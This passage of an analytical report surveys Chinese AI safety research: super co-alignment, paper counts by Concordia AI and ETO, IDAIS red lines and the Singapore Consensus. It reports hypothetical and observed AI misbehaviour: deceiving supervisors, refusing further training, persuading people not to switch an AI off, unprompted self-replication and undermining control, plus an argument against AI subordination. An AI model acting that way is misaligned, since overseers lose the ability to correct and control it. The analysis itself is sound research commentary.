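There is little evidence from outside the laboratory's circle. ReSI has co-authors at the National University of Singapore, but Zhou and several other members of the Shanghai group also worked on it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks from robots and other physical systems, cites safe-by-coevolution in one sentence of a passage on agents that modify themselves, but does not test the idea. Russell sat on a panel with Zhou at the 2025 conference, but that is not evidence that either changed the other's research.

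### Values that people and machines would set together

Zeng Yi's group starts from superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. One approach is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In an early experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, which still recovered much of its full ability.

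Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, think that this approach will fail with a superintelligence. A stronger system could deceive its supervisor without being caught. It might also refuse to keep learning from that supervisor, whereas today's experiments assume a willing learner. Zeng and colleagues also see no logical reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights of its own, including privacy and continued existence.

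Zeng and colleagues propose "super co-alignment", in which people and advanced AI would work out shared values together and both would change. People would accept duties such as respecting an AI's privacy, and AI would accept duties such as altruism and keeping people safe. Both would commit to trusting each other and respecting different kinds of intelligence. People and AI would start designing values together only when AI reached general intelligence or superintelligence, because earlier systems could not take part. Zeng and colleagues admit that none of this guarantees harmony.

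The mechanism has an external and an internal part. In the external part, automated tools would inspect a system's internals for values that differ from human ones, then locate and correct the cause, while people kept the final decision. In the internal part, developers would build moral behaviour in steps. A system would first acquire a sense of self, including awareness of its actions' effects. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and to respond to their suffering as if it were its own. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition, moral reasoning and altruism to follow. They want developers to start now, while people can still control AI, and compare the process to teaching a child.

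The nearest Western counterpart is Russell's work on assistance games. In *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In an assistance game, the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are, so it has to learn them from the person.

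This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it is considering an action that has an even chance of being worth +10 or −20 to the person:

> act without asking: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5
>
> do nothing: 0
>
> ask, and act only if the person agrees: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = +5

The machine does best by asking if the person knows which case is true and asking takes little effort. Zeng and colleagues object that such methods rely only on human feedback and guidelines, so the machine never learns to recognise values for itself. This is a little unfair to assistance games, in which the machine actively infers what people want. A defender could add that a machine can keep track of changing human values without helping to decide what they should be.

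The difference is clearest when an AI changes what people want. Suppose an AI persuades most of a country's citizens that switching it off would be wrong. This is a failure in an assistance game that aims to serve the preferences people already had, because the AI has changed those preferences. Under super co-alignment it might be a success, since human values have adapted to life with AI. By the tests set out earlier, Zeng and colleagues have reformulated the problem, because the same behaviour can fail one standard and meet the other.

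Their version leaves open how to tell a legitimate change in human values from manipulation. Mutual trust doesn't settle this, because a good manipulator also wins trust. Zeng and colleagues recognise that a system which understands people well could use that understanding to deceive them, and they rely on outside oversight and fixed red lines to prevent it. But they argued against one-way alignment on the grounds that people would be unable to oversee a superintelligence. The human veto raises a similar difficulty, because people who keep the final decision are still imposing their values when it matters most, while giving it up means losing control.

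Early training is the best answer available to Zeng and colleagues, since a system that already cared about people might not need a supervisor who could outwit it. The elasticity results offer some indirect support because they suggest that the effects of early training are the hardest to remove, but those experiments did not test empathy. Zeng and colleagues also cite studies in which artificial agents with a simple form of empathy put others' interests before their own. Members of the same team ran those studies, and an agent's behaviour in a designed dilemma is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

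The rejection of one-way control is not unique to this group. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) recommends defining alignment without requiring the complete subordination of AI, and bases its definition on goals that give humans and AI an incentive to cooperate. It argues partly from the ethics of slavery, comparing the demand for total obedience to a nineteenth-century diagnosis that treated escape from slavery as a disease.

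### Wang Yangming and the untrained machine

Zeng and colleagues draw part of their argument from Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. In a four-sentence summary of his teaching, Wang said that the mind is originally without good or evil, that both appear when intentions arise, that people know the difference through innate moral knowledge, and that they should act on this knowledge by doing good and removing evil.

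Zeng and colleagues apply this to language models. An untrained model has neither good nor evil, and a model trained on human data contains both. Human feedback is supposed to teach the model to know one from the other. They argue that it can't, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self, while current systems only process information.

This gives researchers a value to endorse and a question to investigate: can a system without a sense of self tell good from evil, or can it only reproduce other people's verdicts? Researchers could train two otherwise similar systems, give only one a model of itself and of others, and compare them in moral situations their training did not cover. If they behaved alike, the argument that safety requires a self would be much weaker. A critic could also deny that the distinction matters for safety, since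 a machine that reliably avoids harm is safe whether or not it understands why.

Zeng and colleagues read Wang loosely. Wang held that the mind without good or evil already has the innate knowledge to distinguish them, whereas an untrained network has no knowledge. The claim that thinking needs a self comes from Descartes, whom they cite in the same passage. They draw on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of how morality grew out of mammals' care for their young for the mechanism. They use Wang to explain what current AI lacks, but their proposed remedy would be the same without him.

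Super co-alignment has had less visible uptake than the Shanghai proposals. The paper has authors at several Beijing institutions, including Peking University, but there is little sign that unaffiliated groups have tested the idea. Shortly before the paper appeared, other Chinese researchers were still working on the one-way problem. According to Concordia AI, a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy reported in January 2025 that a debate between two strong models can help a weak model supervise them. The study of recursive critiques, which also addressed one-way oversight, came partly from Zeng's own academy.

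## Reports that count Chinese safety research

A count of Chinese safety papers would include Safe RLHF and super co-alignment as one paper each, provided the compilers recognised both as safety research. Two organisations publish such counts in English. Concordia AI has issued a long survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, since October 2023, alongside its newsletter. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington.

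### How Concordia AI selects papers

The second edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only papers on frontier models, which in practice meant large models and AI models for scientific research. It found an average of 6 papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six, so the total was roughly 130.

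The compilers sorted the papers under headings inspired by the taxonomies of Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco:

- **Alignment.** Controlling what AI systems tend to do, and making their actions good for society.
- **Robustness.** Withstanding attacks and other disturbances from outside.
- **Systemic safety.** Wider risks such as cyberattacks, the misuse of science and deepfakes.
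- **Monitoring.** Detecting dangerous capabilities, explaining what happens inside a model, and finding hidden backdoors.

Concordia AI counted more papers on alignment than on any other topic. It found few that explain how models work internally, but notes that much of this work uses smaller models, which its selection rule excluded.

The compilers identified the leading groups from the last two or three names on each paper, who probably guided the research. A group counted as "key" if at least one of its members held that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the first edition, even though the number of papers had more than doubled. The number of groups fell because the threshold for inclusion was much higher. Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua merged into one entry, and four new ones were added. The eleven included Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing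 and a team at ByteDance whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

Concordia AI used prizes and citations to estimate quality. In eight of the eleven groups, a senior author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference, or appeared on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in a field. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and slow to change. Both also cover a researcher's whole career in machine learning, so they are little indication of the quality of the safety papers.

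Concordia AI released the current edition of its report in July 2026, with an interactive website. It counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, compared with around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It also counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

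The April total is nearly four times the monthly average of early 2024, so the growth is real, even if a single month is a weak basis for comparison. The rise from 11 groups to 28 is harder to interpret, and EconoTimes does not give the rule for counting a group. If the threshold is still three papers, more groups will meet it as everyone publishes more, whether or not any new team has entered the field. If Concordia AI has changed the threshold again, the two numbers measure different things.

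EconoTimes also warns that paper counts don't measure funding or jobs. It cites an essay by Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which describes independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". Foreign non-profits can't easily fund them, because they must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. This lack of funding affects who can define research problems. MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda as a small non-profit outside any university, when few academics would have funded the work. If Corvino is right, a researcher in Beijing with an equally unfashionable problem would struggle to find a similar organization in which to work on it.

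### Georgetown's larger net

ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard last updated in August 2026, covers far more research. ETO counts an article as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with as few harmful side effects as possible. This definition includes research on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, testing and monitoring for systems of any size.

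By this definition, organisations in China contributed to 6,772 articles from 2019 to 2024, or about 1,100 a year. Concordia AI's 2024 dataset averages about 120 a year. The two cover different periods, but most of the gap comes from how their compilers defined safety.

Nobody could read so many articles, so ETO trained a program to sort them:

1. Georgetown staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds.
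2. The team assembled simple rules for guessing whether an article concerned safety, many of them based on keywords. It kept the rules whose guesses were right at least 74% of the time.
3. Those rules together labelled a much larger set of articles.
4. The team trained a classifier on these rough labels, tested it on articles it had held back, and ran it on every English-language AI article in Georgetown's collection.

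The dashboard can also filter for highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the 10% with the most citations in each year of publication. The American shares imply about 56,000 articles in all and about 5,500 highly cited ones, which fits that definition. Dividing a country's highly cited articles by all its articles gives the share that reaches the top 10%. For the United States, this is 1,643 ÷ 11,829 = 13.9%. The other columns below come from ETO.

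| Country | All articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Highly cited articles | Highly cited as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |

By definition, 10% of articles worldwide are highly cited. Articles from China were about as likely as those from the United States to be highly cited, and both countries exceeded the world average. India published nearly as many articles as Britain but had fewer than a third as many in the top tenth. Singapore's share was at least 17.7%, higher than that of China or the United States. It had 165 highly cited articles and no more than 931 in total, since it was outside the ten most productive countries and Japan,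 the tenth, had 931.

This ratio is a fairer comparison than average citations per article, which were 48.1 for the United States, 35.5 for China and 13 for India. Indian output grew about sixteenfold in five years, so most Indian articles are recent and have had little time to be cited. Ranking each year's articles separately removes most of that disadvantage, but India still scores low. This may be partly because of whom researchers choose to cite, a problem for any measure based on citations.

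Joint work complicates the comparison between China and the United States because an article with one author in Beijing and another in Berkeley counts in full for both countries. If such articles are cited more than others, they raise both countries' ratios, and the increase can't be credited to either country alone.

The count also treats every article in the top tenth alike, so a paper that a whole line of research builds on counts the same as one that only just qualified. Tsinghua University had 145 highly cited articles, more than any other organisation, and they made up 24.7% of its output. Carnegie Mellon University had 126, or 19.5% of its output, but they averaged 365.7 citations each, compared with 162.9 for Tsinghua's. Some of that difference may be due to the articles' ages.

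Comparing ETO's successive editions is even riskier, because the figures would seem to show a collapse in the American share. The first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found American authors on 40% of articles. The figure was 30% in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, and it is now 21%. The Chinese share was 12% each time.

The collapse is mostly an artefact. About 13,500 of the 45,000 articles in the second count (30 per cent) were American, but the newest count has only 11,829 American articles, even though it drops 2018 and adds the much busier 2024. The data must have changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better information on authors' affiliations, which is the most likely cause. Some articles still have no affiliation listed.

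### Why the counting is circular

Counts of Chinese safety papers can't show whether Chinese researchers accept the field's list of problems. The compilers picked papers that matched an existing idea of safety, then filed them under existing headings such as alignment, robustness and monitoring. They left out papers about anything else, so the counts would suggest agreement even if many Chinese researchers were working on other problems.

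Concordia AI's search for papers on frontier safety could have found almost none, but it found more each year. So the counts are good evidence that more people in China are working on problems of the kind Hendrycks lists. They can't show whether those people would have chosen the problems themselves, or what else they think the field should study.

Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark tests whether a model's answers are harmless by the usual standards and whether they respect Chinese values such as harmony. A model could pass an English harmlessness test and fail FLAMES, so the benchmark changes what counts as failure. The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's report describes the Chinese values in one line, but its statistics count FLAMES as one more paper on evaluations, the same as a benchmark that keeps the usual definition of harm.

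ETO's rules also ordinarily exclude research agendas from safety research. An article is less likely to count if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future work, or if it is research on public policy. These rules would exclude MIRI's agenda. They would probably also exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did more than any other paper to give machine-learning researchers their list of safety problems, if it had come out a few years later. Among the Chinese papers, Safe RLHF and the elasticity study should easily count, but *Towards AI-45° Law* and the proposal for super co-alignment are much more doubtful. The count therefore tends to include Chinese work that largely accepted a problem as given and omit the work that tried hardest to restate it.

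If researchers in one country write 100 papers on defending image classifiers against attack, and researchers in another write 80 such papers and 20 that argue for a different set of problems, the first country scores 100 and the second perhaps 80. The second country then looks like the smaller contributor, even though it did more to shape the field's questions. The rule applies equally to American and Chinese agendas, so it does not directly favour either country, but it means the count cannot measure how much any country shaped those questions.

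Keywords add to the difficulty because the labelling rules are based partly on words connected with ETO's definition, and a team that poses a new problem may need new words for it. The invented Nairobi team's paper on shared phones might mention households, marriage and chat histories but contain none of the keywords.

ETO's collection contains only articles with English titles and abstracts, and the compilers warn that leaving out work published solely in Chinese could affect China's numbers. The missing articles are not a random sample, because researchers who write only in Chinese are presumably addressing colleagues at home. Hountondji distinguished such discussions from those scholars hold with readers abroad. If Chinese researchers argue among themselves about what *anquan* should include, the argument would appear in the articles that ETO leaves out.

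The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, as Concordia AI acknowledges. Its 2024 edition includes AI safety but excludes autonomous weapons and most of AI security, such as protecting a model's data or the buildings that house it. It does include attacks that make a model misbehave and the use of AI for hacking. This division is a sensible way to explain the field to English speakers. But the same edition reports that China's industry associations work mainly on content and data security, so its paper count excludes much of what they would call AI *anquan*.

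ETO's phrase "intended functions" also relies on an assumption. When the makers of a system have not stated their intentions, the compilers assume that they did not intend anything a reasonable third party would condemn, for example because it is illegal. This works anywhere for a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, but reasonable third parties in Beijing and Boston may disagree about whether anything went wrong when a chatbot discusses a banned political subject.

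### The case for counting this way

ETO's *Documentation* for a related tool says there is no objectively correct answer to whether an article is AI safety research. ETO describes its numbers as estimates and acknowledges that the classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong. It also warns that readers with a narrower idea of safety may have a different body of work in mind.

ETO chose a definition broad enough to cover many plausible ones and detailed enough for different people to apply consistently. Consistency is a fair reason to leave out research agendas, because two annotators can usually agree on whether an article tests a model against attacks, but not on whether an essay has actually reframed a problem. ETO also wants articles to connect directly to working systems, so one on getting an AI system to follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that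 utilitarianism is the best moral theory probably would not.

Concordia AI restricted its dataset to frontier models to keep it clearly defined and reliable, and it accepts that this excludes many relevant papers. A good argument for its headings, which it does not make, is that readers in London or San Francisco already know what robustness and monitoring mean and can compare Chinese work with their own. A survey organised by Chinese categories would tell them more about how Chinese researchers see the field, but would be harder to use.

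These are sound choices for measuring how much research people do, but finding out who defines the problems needs a different procedure. A researcher would start from papers that change how a problem is formulated, then read the papers that cite them to check whether unconnected teams changed their formulations too. This is slow and would yield a few dozen judgements instead of thousands of data points.

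Funding calls could also show who defines research problems, because a funder has to describe a problem before paying anyone to solve it. Concordia AI's 2024 edition lists three calls from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, including the first to invite projects on value alignment. The largest offered 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), and one of its eleven research directions covered poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, misleading inputs, fairness and reliability. Those terms were already familiar abroad, so the foundation had some say over which existing problems got priority but did not add a new one.

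### Who reads the reports, and what they argue

Concordia AI published its first survey just before the Bletchley summit, where its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees. By the following May, Concordia AI had briefed more than a dozen other organisations, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution, the Tony Blair Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. By then, Politico and Sixth Tone had also covered the report, and Jeffrey Ding had recommended it in ChinAI. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, later presented an edition of the report to AI safety specialists in *AI Policy in China*. Because time was short, Ng spoke only about policy, not the technical research.

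In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account and adds that Google DeepMind had also taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI. According to Ng, the American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would slow down advanced AI if the United States did, and in how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Both are reasonable questions, but neither addresses whether Chinese researchers would draw up a different list of risks.

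Western analysts have used Chinese papers in much the same way. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment cited a growing number of research papers, along with public statements and government documents, as evidence that China shares the concern about extreme risks. The papers support that conclusion to some extent, since people seldom spend years studying a danger they think is imaginary. But a student may also study jailbreaks because conferences accept papers on them. The public statements are better evidence of concern than the papers, which are more useful for judging researchers' skill.

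Concordia AI has an interest in how readers see Chinese research, because it proposes ways for other countries to cooperate with China and wrote the Shanghai risk framework with the laboratory that co-authored a tenth of the papers in Concordia's latest count. But it also published its 2024 dataset and selection rules, so a sceptic could check them. The China AI Bulletin, a newer English-language newsletter that also tracks technical safety papers, defends this kind of work by arguing that people who discuss international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of what is happening in China.

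China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a much less favorable count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Nine of those results were available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, and without an American figure for comparison, the percentage doesn't show that Chinese companies are unusual.

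Both counts can be right because most of the key research groups are at universities, while companies release the models. A country can therefore produce more safety papers every year without its companies publishing more tests. Advocates of cooperation will quote the 57 papers, while advocates of tougher policy towards China will prefer the 3.6%.

After Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for their equivalents in China. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, among others, because their work resembled that of the Western institutes. Safety was not Shanghai AI Lab's stated focus, but it ran a widely used platform for testing models. The platform included safety tests from other groups, such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives true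 answers.

China's lack of its own AI safety institute had partly shut it out of important technical discussions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. In February 2025, several existing Chinese institutions launched a joint body that the Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its early website was only in English. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development before safety.

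## International dialogues and jointly written research agendas

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met repeatedly to write joint statements on which AI risks matter and what researchers should do about them. These statements are more direct evidence of who defines the field's problems than paper counts are. But a signature shows only that someone attended the meeting, and whoever drafts the text usually has more say over the questions. Organisers tend to publish the signatories' names but not the drafts.

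### Who runs the dialogues

Four scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Two were from Western universities, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two were from Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The organisers, however, were all Western. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists three partners: CHAI itself, the Ditchley Foundation, and FAR AI, a non-profit that supports safety research.

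Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the Ditchley meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a project of FAR AI and left in the second half of 2024. It is now an independent non-profit, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which removes one conflict of interest, but the dialogues' website does not list donors. Local partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice and, for the 2025 meeting, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab.

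IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists everyone who signed the first four statements but doesn't explain how the organisers chose them. Chinese institutions accounted for 4 of the 19 signatories at Ditchley, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 12 of 32 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The last three figures include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who is listed without an institution. Later signatories also included people from outside universities: the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance in Beijing, a researcher from Anthropic in Venice, and two people from CAICT in Shanghai. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting but is not among its signatories.

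The later meetings lasted two to four days. In Beijing, the participants discussed risks and regulation on the first day, agreed on a statement, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The Venice participants also had a text ready for visiting policymakers by the second day. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists and governance experts in London drafted and signed their statement within three days. The Beijing text covers red lines, model registration, audits, market access and research budgets. Two dozen people could hardly have written all that in a day, so somebody probably brought a draft, but IDAIS publishes only the final statements.

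### What the five statements ask for

| Meeting | Main requests to researchers |
|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Systems that are demonstrably aligned, robust and under human control |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Tests and guarantees to show that a system will not cross five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, and ways to verify claims about AI |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Assurance against deceptive systems, verifiable red lines, and systems that are safe by design |
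| London, April 2026 | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and better safeguards, especially for open models |

The Ditchley requests were familiar from MIRI's agenda, which had covered alignment and human control, and from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had covered robustness and oversight. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They asked for clear red lines, which they did not yet define, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies.

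The English and Chinese versions of the statement in the CHAI release differ slightly. The English version requires AI systems to be aligned with their designers' intent and with "appropriate norms and values". The Chinese version has social norms and values (*shehui guifan yu jiazhiguan*) instead of "appropriate" ones. A reader of the English version who thinks a society's norms are unjust can call them inappropriate and still satisfy the statement. The Chinese wording leaves less room for this, so the signatories did not quite agree on what AI systems should be aligned with.

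In Beijing they defined the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, and its signatories call the list incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and also help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
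- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

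Researchers still have to decide what "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean, and even the more exact wording on replication is open to dispute. The systems in the Fudan experiments copied themselves without help, but only after a person had told them to. They crossed the line if replication requires both human approval and assistance, but arguably not if approval is enough. The signatories wanted such questions settled before there was a real risk of a system crossing a line. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

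Much of the list has clear Western precedents. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already written about self-improving machines and the pursuit of resources, and mathematical proof of safety is Russell's research programme. The term "red line" could have come from either Chinese or Western participants. Chinese officials use *hongxian* for limits such as the minimum area of farmland, and Western diplomats also talk about red lines. Zeng Yi signed the first three statements and wrote a paper with Guan and colleagues in Beijing on red lines against existential risk. He is a plausible contributor to the list, but this does not show that he proposed any part of it.

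Other Chinese researchers soon adopted the Beijing list, regardless of who wrote it. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Concordia AI urged governments to define concrete red lines and pointed to the dialogue as a model. That December, Shanghai AI Lab put the list's red lines on its graph of capability and safety.

### Yellow lines and two versions of Venice

The best candidate for a Chinese contribution comes from the Venice meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe.

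Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen suggested yellow warning lines in addition to red ones at the World AI Conference that July, two months before Venice. Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, who later wrote up the idea with him, both signed the Venice statement. They may have brought the idea to Venice, but both groups trace it to earlier American work. The Venice signatories write that their approach builds on voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies, and the Shanghai researchers presented the yellow line as an extension of Anthropic's policy.

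The other main request was for research on verification, so that states could check developers' safety claims and, eventually, one another's. Possible methods include independent audits, software that logs what a system does, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists in many countries to fund this work so that no single state controlled it. Verification is a research problem only because states distrust one another, so a list drawn up inside one country could easily omit it. The statement does not show which side raised it.

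The recommendations from the Venice meeting appear in two different wordings, which is rare evidence of redrafting. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels, gives one version, and the copy of the official statement in AGORA, the Georgetown database, gives the other. Gardels is an adviser to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting.

| Subject | Gardels's version | AGORA's copy |
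|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | Eventually a third of AI research and development | A significant fraction of global AI research and development spending |
| What a safety case must do | Demonstrate a low probability of harm, transparently and explainably | Give a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community |

The change to the safety case is substantial. Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but most scientists distrust the assumptions behind the figure. The developer could claim to have met the standard in Gardels's version, but would clearly fail the one in the AGORA copy. The change counts as reformulating the problem under the test for meetings set out earlier, but neither version shows who asked for it, or whether that person worked in Montreal, Berkeley or Beijing.

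### From deception to cyberattacks

In July 2025, the signatories wrote in Shanghai that some existing systems already had the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier, they had described loss of control mainly as a future danger. Concordia AI noted this change of tone and found that much of the rest repeated earlier statements. The signatories included at least one Chinese researcher with relevant experimental evidence, Pan Xudong of Fudan, the lead author of the self-replication study.

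The request for systems that are safe by design resembles the slogan "Make Safe AI" from Shanghai AI Lab, a partner in the meeting. Once again, though, the idea also had a Western advocate at the meeting, Russell, who had used the same slogan in 2023 and also signed.

The April 2026 London statement is mostly about people who misuse AI. Its signatories expected groups with very little capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity for testing models, and developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data, especially for open models. This last request is inconvenient for Chinese companies, whose leading models are mostly open, so the Chinese signatories were not simply protecting their industry.

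The statement concerns "non-state actors" and largely leaves out attacks by states. This choice lets Chinese and American scientists warn about hacking without accusing each other's governments. It may be the clearest effect of joint authorship, because participants can agree more easily on a problem that neither government causes.

Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints an official Chinese translation followed by what it labels the English original, and the two differ on who counts as an attacker. A footnote in the English defines non-state actors as including individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a ministry's orders could therefore fit the English definition but not the Chinese. The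 figures in the closing appeal also differ, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This second difference looks like a translation error.

A Chinese university calls the English text the original, so the participants evidently settled the wording in English. This gave people who draft in English every day an advantage in shaping the text.

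### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has produced a much more detailed agenda. In April 2025, it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, and the result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), appeared with a cover date of 8 May. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out research on policy. The contributors divided the work into three areas:

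- **Risk assessment.** Measuring how severe and how likely a harm is, which includes audits, forecasts, tests for dangerous capabilities and secure access for outside evaluators.
- **Development.** Specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification, and verifying that it complies.
- **Control.** Monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary, and helping society to adapt.

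The boundaries depend on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it is part of the system, and to control if the system is only the language model behind it.

The second area is broad enough to cover problems not listed under it. It includes validation, which means checking that the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. The hypothetical Nairobi team's complaint about medical refusals would fit there, since the chatbot did exactly what its designers had specified. However, someone would still have to raise the problem, and fitting the classification would not make it a priority.

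According to the document, an expert planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft, sent it to all participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Three committee members were at American institutions, two at Canadian ones, two at Chinese ones, and one in Singapore. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and on earlier lists of research priorities. The named sources of those lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American standards agency NIST, but no Chinese organisation. One source cited only as "Ji" is probably the survey of alignment research from Peking University. So most participants started from a draft that others had compiled largely from Western lists. The date on the cover is only twelve days after the conference, which was too little time to rebuild the draft.

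Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026. The table below counts each person named in either edition once, including committee members, writers and, in 2026, the secretariat. It assigns each person to the country of their first listed institution. For companies, this is the country where they are headquartered, so everyone at Google DeepMind counts as British.

| Country of institution | 2025 | 2026 |
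|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 32 |
| Singapore | 21 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 7 |
| China | 15 | 22 |
| Canada | 8 | 3 |
| France, Netherlands, Switzerland and Australia | 6 | 5 |
| Japan and South Korea | 4 | 3 |
| India and the United Arab Emirates | 0 | 3 |
| International bodies and institutions without a clear home country | 3 | 14 |
| **Total** | **113** | **120** |

The Chinese share clearly rose, from about 13% in 2025 to at least 18% in 2026, but small changes in the other rows are unreliable because the last group in 2026 is large. The kinds of institution changed even more. In 2025, the Chinese contributors came from universities, public research institutes and Concordia AI. In 2026, they also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the security company RealAI, and two from CAICT.

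The count also depends heavily on the rule for assigning people to countries. Zhang HongJiang signed IDAIS statements as a chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, but the 2025 Consensus lists him with a company and a foundation in Singapore, so he counts as Chinese in the IDAIS statements and as Singaporean in the Consensus.

### What changed in the second edition

Casper, Mindermann and their fellow contributors kept the basic structure but made societal resilience, which had been the last heading under control in 2025, a fourth area. They did so because misuse and malfunctions had increased, which they took as evidence that prevention alone was not enough. They also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem from control to the new area, and added a heading there on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

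They also marked some problems as more urgent:

- **Misuse.** Research on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual images made without consent, with more attention to recovery when prevention fails.
- **Open models.** Safeguards that survive when somebody retrains a downloaded model, and tests that include deliberate retraining for harm.
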